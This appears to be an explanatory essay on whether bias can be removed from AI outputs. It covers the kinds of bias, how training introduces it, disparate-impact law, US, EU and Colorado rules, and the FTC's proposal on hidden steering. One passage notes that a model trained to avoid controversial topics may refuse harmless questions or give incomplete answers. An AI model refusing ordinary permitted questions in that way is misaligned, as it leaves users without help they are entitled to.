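# Whether bias can be eliminated from AI outputs, and what regulation should target instead

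## What bias in an AI output is and where it comes from

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic deviation of a system's outputs from some standard, which may be a true value, a legal rule, a moral norm or political even-handedness. A face recognition program that misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned ones is biased, and so is a chatbot that treats one political party better than another. Lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have written rules to reduce bias, while critics answer that no system can be free of it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency, has proposed treating the secret steering of AI outputs towards ideological ends as consumer deception. People in this debate use the word "bias" for different things, as two disputes from 2025 show.

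In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over their chatbots' answers to one prompt: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had all placed Donald Trump last. Bailey thought this plainly false, since Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. In his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, he suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer law. *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies*, by the news agency JTA, reported that the chatbots had cited Trump's use of the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, with whom Trump had once dined. All of these things happened,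 but the historical record can't establish how much weight each should have in the ranking.

The other dispute is about a hiring score. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from the firm Workday, and that he was rejected every time. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), written by Judge Rita Lin, let Mobley invite other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Lin wrote that the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them, meaning that a rule that is neutral on its face produces a much worse result for a protected group. The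 plaintiffs have to show a significant gap, name the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone at Workday wanted to keep older people out.

They have not done so yet. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, when Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age at all. The parties in Mobley are disputing facts under a standard set by statute, whereas those in Missouri had no standard to apply to chatbot outputs that anyone could read.

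### Deviation from which standard?

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as "deviation from a standard". A bias in this sense can be harmful, harmless or useful, and the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga (2025), in *AI bias*, instead count only systematic departures from a *genuine* norm, which makes every bias a fault. They also describe a rival account on which biases are useful best guesses under incomplete information. A statute against bias in the neutral sense would forbid things that engineers do deliberately and for good reason. If the statute used the stricter sense, someone would have to decide which norms are genuine. The neutral definition at least requires people to name their standard.

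In statistics, bias is measured against a true value. The bias of an estimate θ̂ of a quantity θ is E[θ̂] − θ, its average error over many samples. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance (how much it varies from sample to sample), so a little bias can reduce that error if it lowers the variance enough. Suppose an employer has hired three graduates of a small college and all three did well. The raw success rate is 100%. A cautious analyst adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes four out of five, or 80%. This method deliberately biases the estimate towards 50%, but its expected squared error is smaller than the raw rate's whenever the true rate lies between about 12% and 88%. Danks and London point out that engineers routinely make choices of this kind to keep a model from treating noise in its training data as a pattern.

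Lawyers usually use "bias" to mean a difference between groups, either in how a system treats them or in how they fare. A hiring program that subtracts points for age treats older applicants differently. A program that isn't given applicants' ages may still reject far more older applicants, perhaps because it rewards recent coursework. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga cite studies that found its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flagged as risky, was twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. There are several ways to measure such a gap, and they can conflict.

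A stereotyped portrayal violates a moral standard about how to depict people, even if it doesn't directly lose anyone a job. A Sicilian-born computer scientist, writing in The Conversation, described asking ChatGPT for a joke about Sicilians and getting one that implied they stink. Political slant, a systematic tilt of content towards one side of a political dispute, violates a standard of neutrality, which can take several forms. A developer might aim to favour nobody, to apply the same procedure to everyone, or to make the answers equally favourable to both sides. These aims can conflict. A chatbot that cites only official statistics applies the same procedure to everyone, but its answers may still favour one party because the statistics suit that party much better.

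Finally, there is a bias that every learning system needs. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner needs some basis besides consistency with its examples for preferring one generalisation to another. Computer scientists now call this inductive bias. For example, if each job applicant is described by three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible kinds of applicant. A hiring rule gives a yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner is shown the right answer for five of the eight kinds, eight rules still fit. For any kind it has not seen, four of those rules give yes and four give no. Without a preference among rules, such as a preference for simpler ones, the learner can only repeat its examples.

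The claim that "no AI can be unbiased" is provably true of inductive bias. But it doesn't follow that an age gap in hiring scores can't be fixed, or that a chatbot must insult Sicilians, because those are biases in a different sense of the word.

### What it would mean to eliminate bias

A demand to eliminate bias has a definite meaning once someone specifies the standard. A laboratory can test whether a system's false match rates for lighter and darker skin tones differ by more than one percentage point, but it can't test a requirement that says only that the system must be unbiased. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. Its training data are badly skewed as a sample of American roads but may be perfectly good as a sample of Pittsburgh's. They also cite figures in which women made up 7.8% of the workforce in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech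 and language pathology. Both professions differ from the population, but whether either differs from what justice requires is a moral question.

Removing a bias under one standard can also create a bias under another. If the law forbids a program from using a fact about a person that helps predict the outcome, the developer faces what Danks and London call a "forced choice". Using the fact breaks the legal standard, and ignoring it makes the predictions statistically worse. They also imagine an algorithm that allocates healthcare. Its developers might train it on data showing the distribution they think is right, instead of the existing one, so that it doesn't perpetuate an unjust state of affairs. The data would then be deliberately biased as a description of the world.

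This conflict underlies much of the present legal dispute. The FTC worries about developers who sacrifice accuracy to an ideological aim, while the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. Which is right depends on where the bias came from. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga trace the errors of face recognition on darker skin largely to training sets with too few dark-skinned faces. Adding more should make the program both fairer and more accurate. Arrest records pose a harder problem for programs that predict crime, because the records show whom the police chose to arrest. A model may predict future arrests very well and future crimes badly, so whether it is accurate depends on which it was supposed to predict.

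The side effects of correcting bias are harder to foresee in chatbots. The computer scientist in The Conversation warns that an engineer who deletes jokes about smelly Sicilian food from the training data cannot know what else the model will unlearn. Conventional toxicity filters, meant to protect people from abuse, wrongly flag some posts in African-American English as offensive.

### How developers make a language model

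A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages, and bias can enter at each of them.

Developers begin by choosing text, mostly from the web, books and computer code. Written text is a lopsided sample of what people think, and only a lopsided part of it is available in bulk. Developers then remove duplicates, spam and material they consider harmful. Using a toxicity filter of the kind just described to remove harmful material unintentionally reduces the amount of African-American English in the training data.

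The next stage is pre-training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in the chosen text "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times as often as by "he", with nothing else to tell the cases apart. The model then does best by giving the two words probabilities in the same nine-to-one ratio. Any other ratio would be a bias relative to the text, though the nine-to-one ratio may itself be a bias by a moral standard. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) explain in their joint comment to the FTC, "accuracy" for a language model, in the strict technical sense, means this match with the distribution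 of its training text. The match does not guarantee that any sentence is true.

A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, or keep writing long after it has answered. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, turns it into a usable assistant. In one common method, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model to give each answer a score *r*, usually assuming that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing it too much.

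This last step can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose the model initially gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. The gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard formulation, ideal training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds go from even to about 58 to 1. Real training only approximates this ideal, and developers can soften the effect. But a modest majority among a few thousand raters can determine nearly everything that millions of users read on a point. A better sample of raters doesn't fully solve this. The three groups quote the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who wrote in 2026 that even raters from a representative cross-section of society are likely to reproduce its current norms and assumptions.

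Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These rules can counter bias from earlier stages. As early as 2023, OpenAI said that the workers who fine-tuned ChatGPT trained it to decline to give opinions on controversial political questions. Such a rule aims for procedural neutrality, but a model that has learned to avoid a subject may refuse harmless questions or give incomplete answers. Someone also has to decide which questions count as controversial, such as whether the safety of a vaccine does.

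The developer's last tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can write one too. Changing the prompt takes minutes and requires no retraining, and a single added sentence may alter every later answer on a topic. Users usually don't see the prompt.

The wording of the user's prompt also matters a great deal. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reported a test of two models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 62 political statements. When asked directly for an opinion, GPT-4 declined in 52 cases and GPT-3.5 in 33. When the prompt made them pick from a list of options, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The test was a reply to a paper claiming that ChatGPT sided with Democrats. Another critic, Colin Fraser,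 found that the paper's result depended on whether the prompt mentioned the average Democrat or the average Republican first. With the order reversed, the answers mostly agreed with the Republicans.

The models have changed since, but a screenshot of a chatbot's answer is still limited evidence of how it usually behaves. The Missouri prompt demanded a ranking of five presidents, so one of them had to come last. One name's position in one list reveals little about how the same chatbots discuss antisemitism, or Trump, with people who ask in the ordinary way. Researchers need records of real use to study that, and the companies hold those records.

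### Scores, conversations and intentions

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". For questions of bias, it helps to sort these into two kinds. A *decision output* is a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to decide about a person, as in hiring or lending. An *expressive output* is text, an image or other content that a user reads or views. The distinction depends on how the output is used, not on the technology. If a bank uses a language model to grade loan applications, the grades are decision outputs even if the model writes them as prose.

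What accuracy means depends on the AI system. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, it is clear for a program that makes medical diagnoses, because doctors can establish the right answer. They say it is less clear for a program that evaluates job applications, and incoherent for the behaviour of a language model as a whole, though single facts in an answer can be right or wrong. These groups have an interest in making this argument because they want the FTC to withdraw its proposal, and their claim about language models is too hasty. One can measure how often a chatbot gets dates wrong, or whether it makes more factual errors about one party than about the other, though such counts cannot establish the correct ranking of five presidents.

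Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can argue with it, rephrase the question or use another chatbot, but a job applicant normally never sees the score. Workday stresses that its customers' recruiters make the decisions, and Bot Mutiny quotes the company describing itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue. That may be a good legal defence, but it is a weaker reason not to worry about the scores, because people tend to defer to machines. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga describe an experiment at Georgia Tech in which participants in a simulated fire followed a robot's directions even after it had led them the wrong way.

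Either kind of output may be biased intentionally or unintentionally. Much bias is *unintended*. For example, researchers have found that a program for grading surgeons' skill from video could rely on unreliable features of the footage, possibly lighting or camera angles, which presumably no one wanted. *Steering* is any choice by a developer that moves outputs in an intended direction. Most steering is routine and welcome, such as teaching a model to stop when it has answered the question. *Undisclosed steering*, in the sense that matters to the law, is steering towards an aim that users did not request, would not expect and were not told about.

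The FTC's proposal addresses this last kind of bias. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal's premise is that companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer possible within technical and resource constraints. A company breaks that promise if it secretly steers answers to serve an agenda, but not if it makes an honest mistake. Critics reply that no model has an unsteered state to return to, a point another law firm, ZwillGen, makes in the title of *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

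Mobley can win without proving that anyone intended the bias. Bailey suspected it was intentional in his case, but the answers alone could not establish that. Trump's last place might have come from the newspapers in the training text, the raters, a written rule or the demand for a ranking. So Bailey asked the companies for internal records and an explanation of whether their algorithms were "coached to treat political viewpoints differently".

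There are four competing views on what the law should do about bias in AI outputs. Civil rights and consumer advocates, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and the National Consumer Law Center, defend legal duties to look for discriminatory bias and reduce it, whether intended or not. The FTC would take action against companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that the government should not correct its balance or accuracy. Others would require developers to publish how their systems behave and leave the choice to users. The call for compulsory transparency reports in AI as Normal Technology supports this view.

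## The case for legal duties to find and reduce bias

The groups that defend bias laws want companies that use AI to make decisions about people to test it for discrimination, fix the problems they find, and give the people it rejects a way to contest the result. They are not asking for software with no bias. A regulator can ask an employer for its rejection rates without believing that an algorithm can be unbiased.

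In July 2026, several of these groups submitted comments urging the FTC to drop its proposal on steered outputs. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law begins with the people whom employers, landlords and lenders score with AI, often without their knowledge or consent. The Committee complains that the FTC ignores these people and worries instead about users whom a bias law might mislead, though the FTC cites no documented case of that happening.

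*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy research and advocacy group, cites the example of Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used face recognition in its shops. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the company, charging that the system had harmed customers, especially those who were black, Asian, Latino or female. It faulted Rite Aid for failing to monitor or test the accuracy of the matches. All face recognition makes mistakes, but Rite Aid hadn't checked how many its system made or whom they harmed. The company settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims.

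EPIC also argues that biased screening is illegal under the statute the FTC relies on. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair commercial practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Losing a flat or a job is a substantial injury, and applicants can't avoid it because the landlord or employer picks the software. EPIC's case is convincing on those two conditions, but it merely asserts that the benefits are too small. That is harder to show, because a screening program that is somewhat worse for one group may still be cheaper and fairer than the manager it replaced.

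### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

American employment law has restricted unintended discrimination for half a century without requiring equal results. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer that meant no harm could still break the Civil Rights Act by using tests that screened out black applicants and had no demonstrated connection to the job. In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb for spotting tests with a disparate impact. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of such an impact.

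Suppose a program selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70. Because this is below 0.80, the employer should expect to justify the program, although the ratio alone does not prove a violation.

One reason is that luck can produce a gap. If the program treated the two groups alike, a gap at least this large would occur about once in a hundred times, so luck is an unlikely explanation here. With only ten applicants in each group, selecting six from one and four from the other would give an even lower ratio, 0.67, but would be almost no evidence of unequal treatment. Conversely, a very large employer that selects 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 49% of 10,000 from another passes the guideline at 0.82, although luck could hardly explain the gap. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

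The other reason is that the employer may have a good defence. Even if applicants prove that a practice caused the gap, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. A removals firm, for example, can require applicants to pass a lifting test even if fewer women pass it. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, and the employer refuses to adopt it. The defence is easier in age cases, such as Derek Mobley's suit against Workday, because employers need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

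In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they first have to discover a gap in outcomes between groups. The newer AI laws are meant to make companies look for such gaps.

### What the laws require

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor computes a ratio like the one above for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group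 that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant's lawyer may cite that figure in a lawsuit. The audit also need not cover age or disability, so a tool could comply with the law and still discriminate on those grounds, as Mobley alleges Workday's does.

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on data. Developers of "high-risk" systems, which include most of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, must examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors, so the Act does not require perfection. A company can't test for racial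 bias without knowing people's race, and European privacy law normally restricts the use of such information. The Act permits its use, with safeguards, where it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A lack of personal data may also be a problem in Mobley's case, since Workday claims that the data his lawyers obtained contain no ages.

These EU rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

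Colorado's first law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), went furthest. It applied to AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, age, sex, disability or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" seems to exclude gaps between groups that an employer can justify under existing law. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the software) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

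For a deployer, this meant running a risk-management programme, completing an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and reviewing each system annually for discrimination. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also lists a defence for companies that follow a recognised risk framework and take specified steps to find and correct violations. A company could therefore obey the act even if its software still had some bias.

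Nobody has ever enforced Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The state delayed its start from February to June 2026 while a work group of industry and consumer representatives negotiated a replacement, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the reasonable-care duty. It also drops the impact assessments, the risk-management policy and the reports to the attorney general, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026). The House passed the 2024 act by 41 votes to 22 and the replacement by 57 to 6.

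| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Looking for bias** | Yearly independent audit | Developer examines its data | Yearly assessment and review by deployer | No duty |
| **Reducing bias** | No duty | Appropriate measures | Reasonable care | No new duty, but older discrimination law applies |
| **Explaining a refusal** | No duty | On request | Principal reasons | The software's role, within 30 days |
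| **Human review of a refusal** | No duty | No right to one, but staff must oversee the system | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| **Start** | July 2023 | December 2027 for hiring and credit | Due June 2026, never enforced | January 2027 |

If a Colorado employer's software helps to reject a 58-year-old applicant in 2027, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role to her in plain language within thirty days. She can ask how to correct factual errors in her data, such as a wrong employment date, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a review by someone who has the power to overrule the decision, considers the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". These protections would help her if the software had made a mistake about her in particular.

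None of it would show whether the software rejects older people more often, because that takes the results of many applicants. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check every year, but the 2026 act does not. The employer is still liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the developer may be too. The new act voids contracts that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This liability gives employers a reason to test their software, but they also have a reason not to, because a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for any test that finds a gap. A legal duty to test removes that choice, which is probably the best argument for having one.

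The legislature doesn't seem to expect much enforcement either. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action. The act provides $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work will need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the 2024 act, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit later that month. The department argues that the act violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes its main argument, which is that a company required to prevent unequal outcomes must "expressly use demographic characteristics" when it builds and uses a model. The department also objects to the act's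 exemption for AI that a company uses solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

The first argument doesn't distinguish measuring a gap from making decisions about people. A company needs to know applicants' race or sex to calculate a four-fifths ratio, but it doesn't have to give that information to the program that scores them. If the company finds that a question on the application form screens out women and predicts nothing, it can delete the question for everyone. Since 1991, federal law has also barred employers from closing a gap in the crudest way, by adjusting test scores or using different pass marks based on race or sex.

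Still, the department has a point, because a company that chooses one test over another because its racial gap is smaller is acting with race in mind. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results, without strong evidence that keeping the results would have been illegal. Companies face less legal risk if they test and fix a program before using it on anyone. The exemption is harder to defend because it excuses differential treatment for one particular aim, though it covers only widening the pool, not choosing from it.

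No court has decided any of this. The judge suspended enforcement on 27 April because a replacement for the act was likely, not because xAI's arguments had succeeded, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports that xAI will not file its motion until Colorado has finished the rules for the act or its successor, and that the suspension will last until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that month that enforcement was still on hold. The new act may therefore take effect in January 2027 before anyone can enforce it.

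McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* predicts that xAI and the Justice Department will challenge the new act as well. They would have fewer grounds, because the new act omits both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption. The FTC still objects to the narrower law and claims that federal consumer law can override such state laws.

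### Discrimination as conduct

Companies might also object that the government can't regulate a model's output because it is speech. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) rejects this argument for hiring and lending, even though it is one of the organisations that most want to protect chatbots from the FTC. It regards a developer's choices about what a chatbot may write as editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. But using a model to decide who gets a job is conduct, and the law has long forbidden discriminatory conduct, with or without a computer.

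The ACLU relies on a 1973 Supreme Court case, *Pittsburgh Press*. The newspaper had printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and the city ordered it to stop. The Court upheld the order even though the columns were speech, because hiring by sex was illegal and the Constitution doesn't protect advertisements for illegal transactions. If the state can regulate a column heading because it assists discrimination, it can presumably regulate a score that an employer uses to turn people away.

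The ACLU's modern example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Mobley's disparate-impact claims could proceed, and a year later she let other applicants join the case. Workday had argued that it was not the employer, but Lin answered that employers had allegedly given its software their traditional job of rejecting candidates, which could make the company liable as their agent. She warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. Her 2024 ruling decided only that the claims could proceed against a vendor, and it did not address a free-speech defence.

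Vendors are the hardest case for the ACLU. An employer that rejects someone has clearly acted, but a software company could say that it only gave an opinion about how well an application fits a job. The ACLU's letter contains a better answer than "discrimination is not speech". The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that sell background reports to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. The FTC used it against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool had wrongly linked some would-be tenants to criminal records, and in July 2026 announced a similar settlement with another screening company, RentGrow. A background report consists entirely of information, yet courts have repeatedly upheld the statute as a legitimate regulation of commercial speech. So even if a hiring score is speech, the state may still be able to regulate it.

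This reasoning does not extend to ordinary chatbot conversations, and Colorado has moved closer to the ACLU's position. The 2024 act exempted chatbots from its list of high-risk systems if their usage policies prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content, which gave developers some reason to restrict what the chatbots wrote. The 2026 act instead exempts a chatbot, whatever opinions its text contains, if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them.

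### Do these duties force false results?

The Justice Department and the ACLU disagree about whether laws against AI bias make systems less accurate, and each is right about some cases. The Department says that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". The ACLU calls this a false dichotomy, since unregulated systems are often wrong and anti-discrimination law can make them more accurate.

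The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The algorithm used a skewed proxy, meaning a substitute measure of what the employer cares about that is more accurate for some groups than others. In a hypothetical pool of 100 men and 100 women, 50 people in each group can do the job well. An algorithm that favours aggressive job hunters picks 40 of the able men and 20 of the other men, but only 20 of the able women and 10 of the other women. It selects half as many women as men and classifies 130 of the 200 people correctly, or 65%. A skills test that picks 40 of the 50 able people and 10 of the 50 others in each group would eliminate the gap and raise accuracy to 80%.

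Suppose an airline has a test that perfectly predicts who will pass its pilot training, and that 60 of 100 applicants from one group would pass but only 42 of 100 from another. These are the numbers from the four-fifths example, so the ratio is again 0.70. If the airline wants to admit 51 from each group, it has to reject nine people who would pass and admit nine who would fail, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 91%. Even raising the ratio to 0.80 would mean admitting six people who would fail. The gap in pass rates may well be the result of bad schools or some other injustice, but changing the predictions won't make those six people pass.

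The Lawyers' Committee replies first that the FTC's theory would make it deceptive to fix a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similarly situated black ones. This is a good reply where the applicants really are equally likely to pay the rent, but in that case rejecting one of them as too risky was already a mistake. Its second reply is that software can't reliably forecast human behaviour, so there is not much accuracy to lose. That is too sweeping, because an unreliable forecast can still be better than a guess. But the worse a score predicts, the less accuracy is lost by changing it, and equalising the results of a worthless test loses none.

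Disparate-impact law treats these cases differently. An employer using the pushiness algorithm would probably lose in court, because it couldn't show that the algorithm measured anything the job required, and the skills test was a better alternative. The airline would have a strong defence for its test, even with a ratio of 0.70. None of the four laws in the table requires equal selection rates regardless of the reason for the gap. If one did, the charge that it forced false results would often be fair. An employer that has never measured its software's results, or checked them against how people went on to perform, doesn't know whether its software is more like the airline's test or the pushiness algorithm.

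## The case for targeting deliberate, undisclosed steering

The basic argument for targeting deliberate, hidden steering rather than honest mistakes is that every developer can comply with such a rule. They can refrain from secretly bending a model's answers towards their own ends, or disclose that they do it. No developer can guarantee that a language model is free of unintended bias, so a law that demanded this would put them all permanently in breach. Secrecy matters because users who have no reason to suspect a slant can't allow for it the way readers can when they know that a newspaper leans left.

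This is a good reason to target secret steering, but a much weaker one for targeting nothing else. The law often punishes carelessness too. If the FTC's charges against Rite Aid were right, the company never meant to misidentify its black customers but chose not to check whether its system was doing so.

The Trump administration has applied the argument first to the AI that the federal government buys and then, through the FTC, to the AI that everyone else buys.

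### What the government will buy

The first stage began on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, except for judgements that the user asked for or can easily discover.

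Because of that exception, the rule is mostly a ban on hidden steering. If an official asks for a speech in favour of a wealth tax, the model may write one, because the official supplied the judgement. If the vendor has told the model to favour wealth taxes whenever anyone mentions the budget, the vendor is in breach unless the official can readily find that out. The order lets a vendor with a slant comply by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results. But the vendor may give those documents to the agency's purchasing office, and the clerk who uses the chatbot may never see them.

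The order's rule is more even-handed than the rest of its text. The only ideology the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. A developer who trained a model to deny that systemic racism exists would also be encoding an ideological judgement.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI", so the version that agencies work from names no ideology. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The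 big developers already publish most of this.

An agency that wants more information can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, and the results of bias tests. In one such test, a tester might ask for a poem praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democratic one, then compare the two. The agency can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any other government, including Colorado and the European Union. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

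The memo sets no pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. It does let them use common sense, and Vought points out that neutrality probably matters less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these terms into their purchasing policies. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

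The order recognises that a customer can insist on things a regulator can't, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market. Less than a year later, the FTC proposed to police hidden steering in that market too.

### How the FTC came to the question

On the day Vought issued his memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on a national framework for AI. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts (overrides) state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump had therefore already decided that the ban can override such laws, and left the FTC to explain why. According to Tech Policy Press, the order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and called for legislation to override conflicting state laws.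 In the order, Trump accused Colorado of making companies "embed ideological bias", though Colorado's original law didn't expressly require this.

The FTC took more than six months to release a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it approved for release by a 2–0 vote on 1 July 2026. The draft appeared in the Federal Register six days later, at 91 FR 41638. At the end of August the Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would create no new offence. Section 5 already applies to companies, and the statement tells them which cases the FTC would like to bring under it. The law firm BCLP (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

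### The argument in five steps

Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception. There must be a claim, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead. It must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. And it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do about the product. The FTC fits AI steering to this test roughly as follows:

1. AI companies tell customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems try to produce the best output possible.
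2. Customers reasonably believe them.
3. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other aim therefore misleads its customers.
4. This matters to customers, who choose AI systems and rely on them because of that promise.
5. A state law can't excuse the deception, and federal law overrides any state law that requires it.

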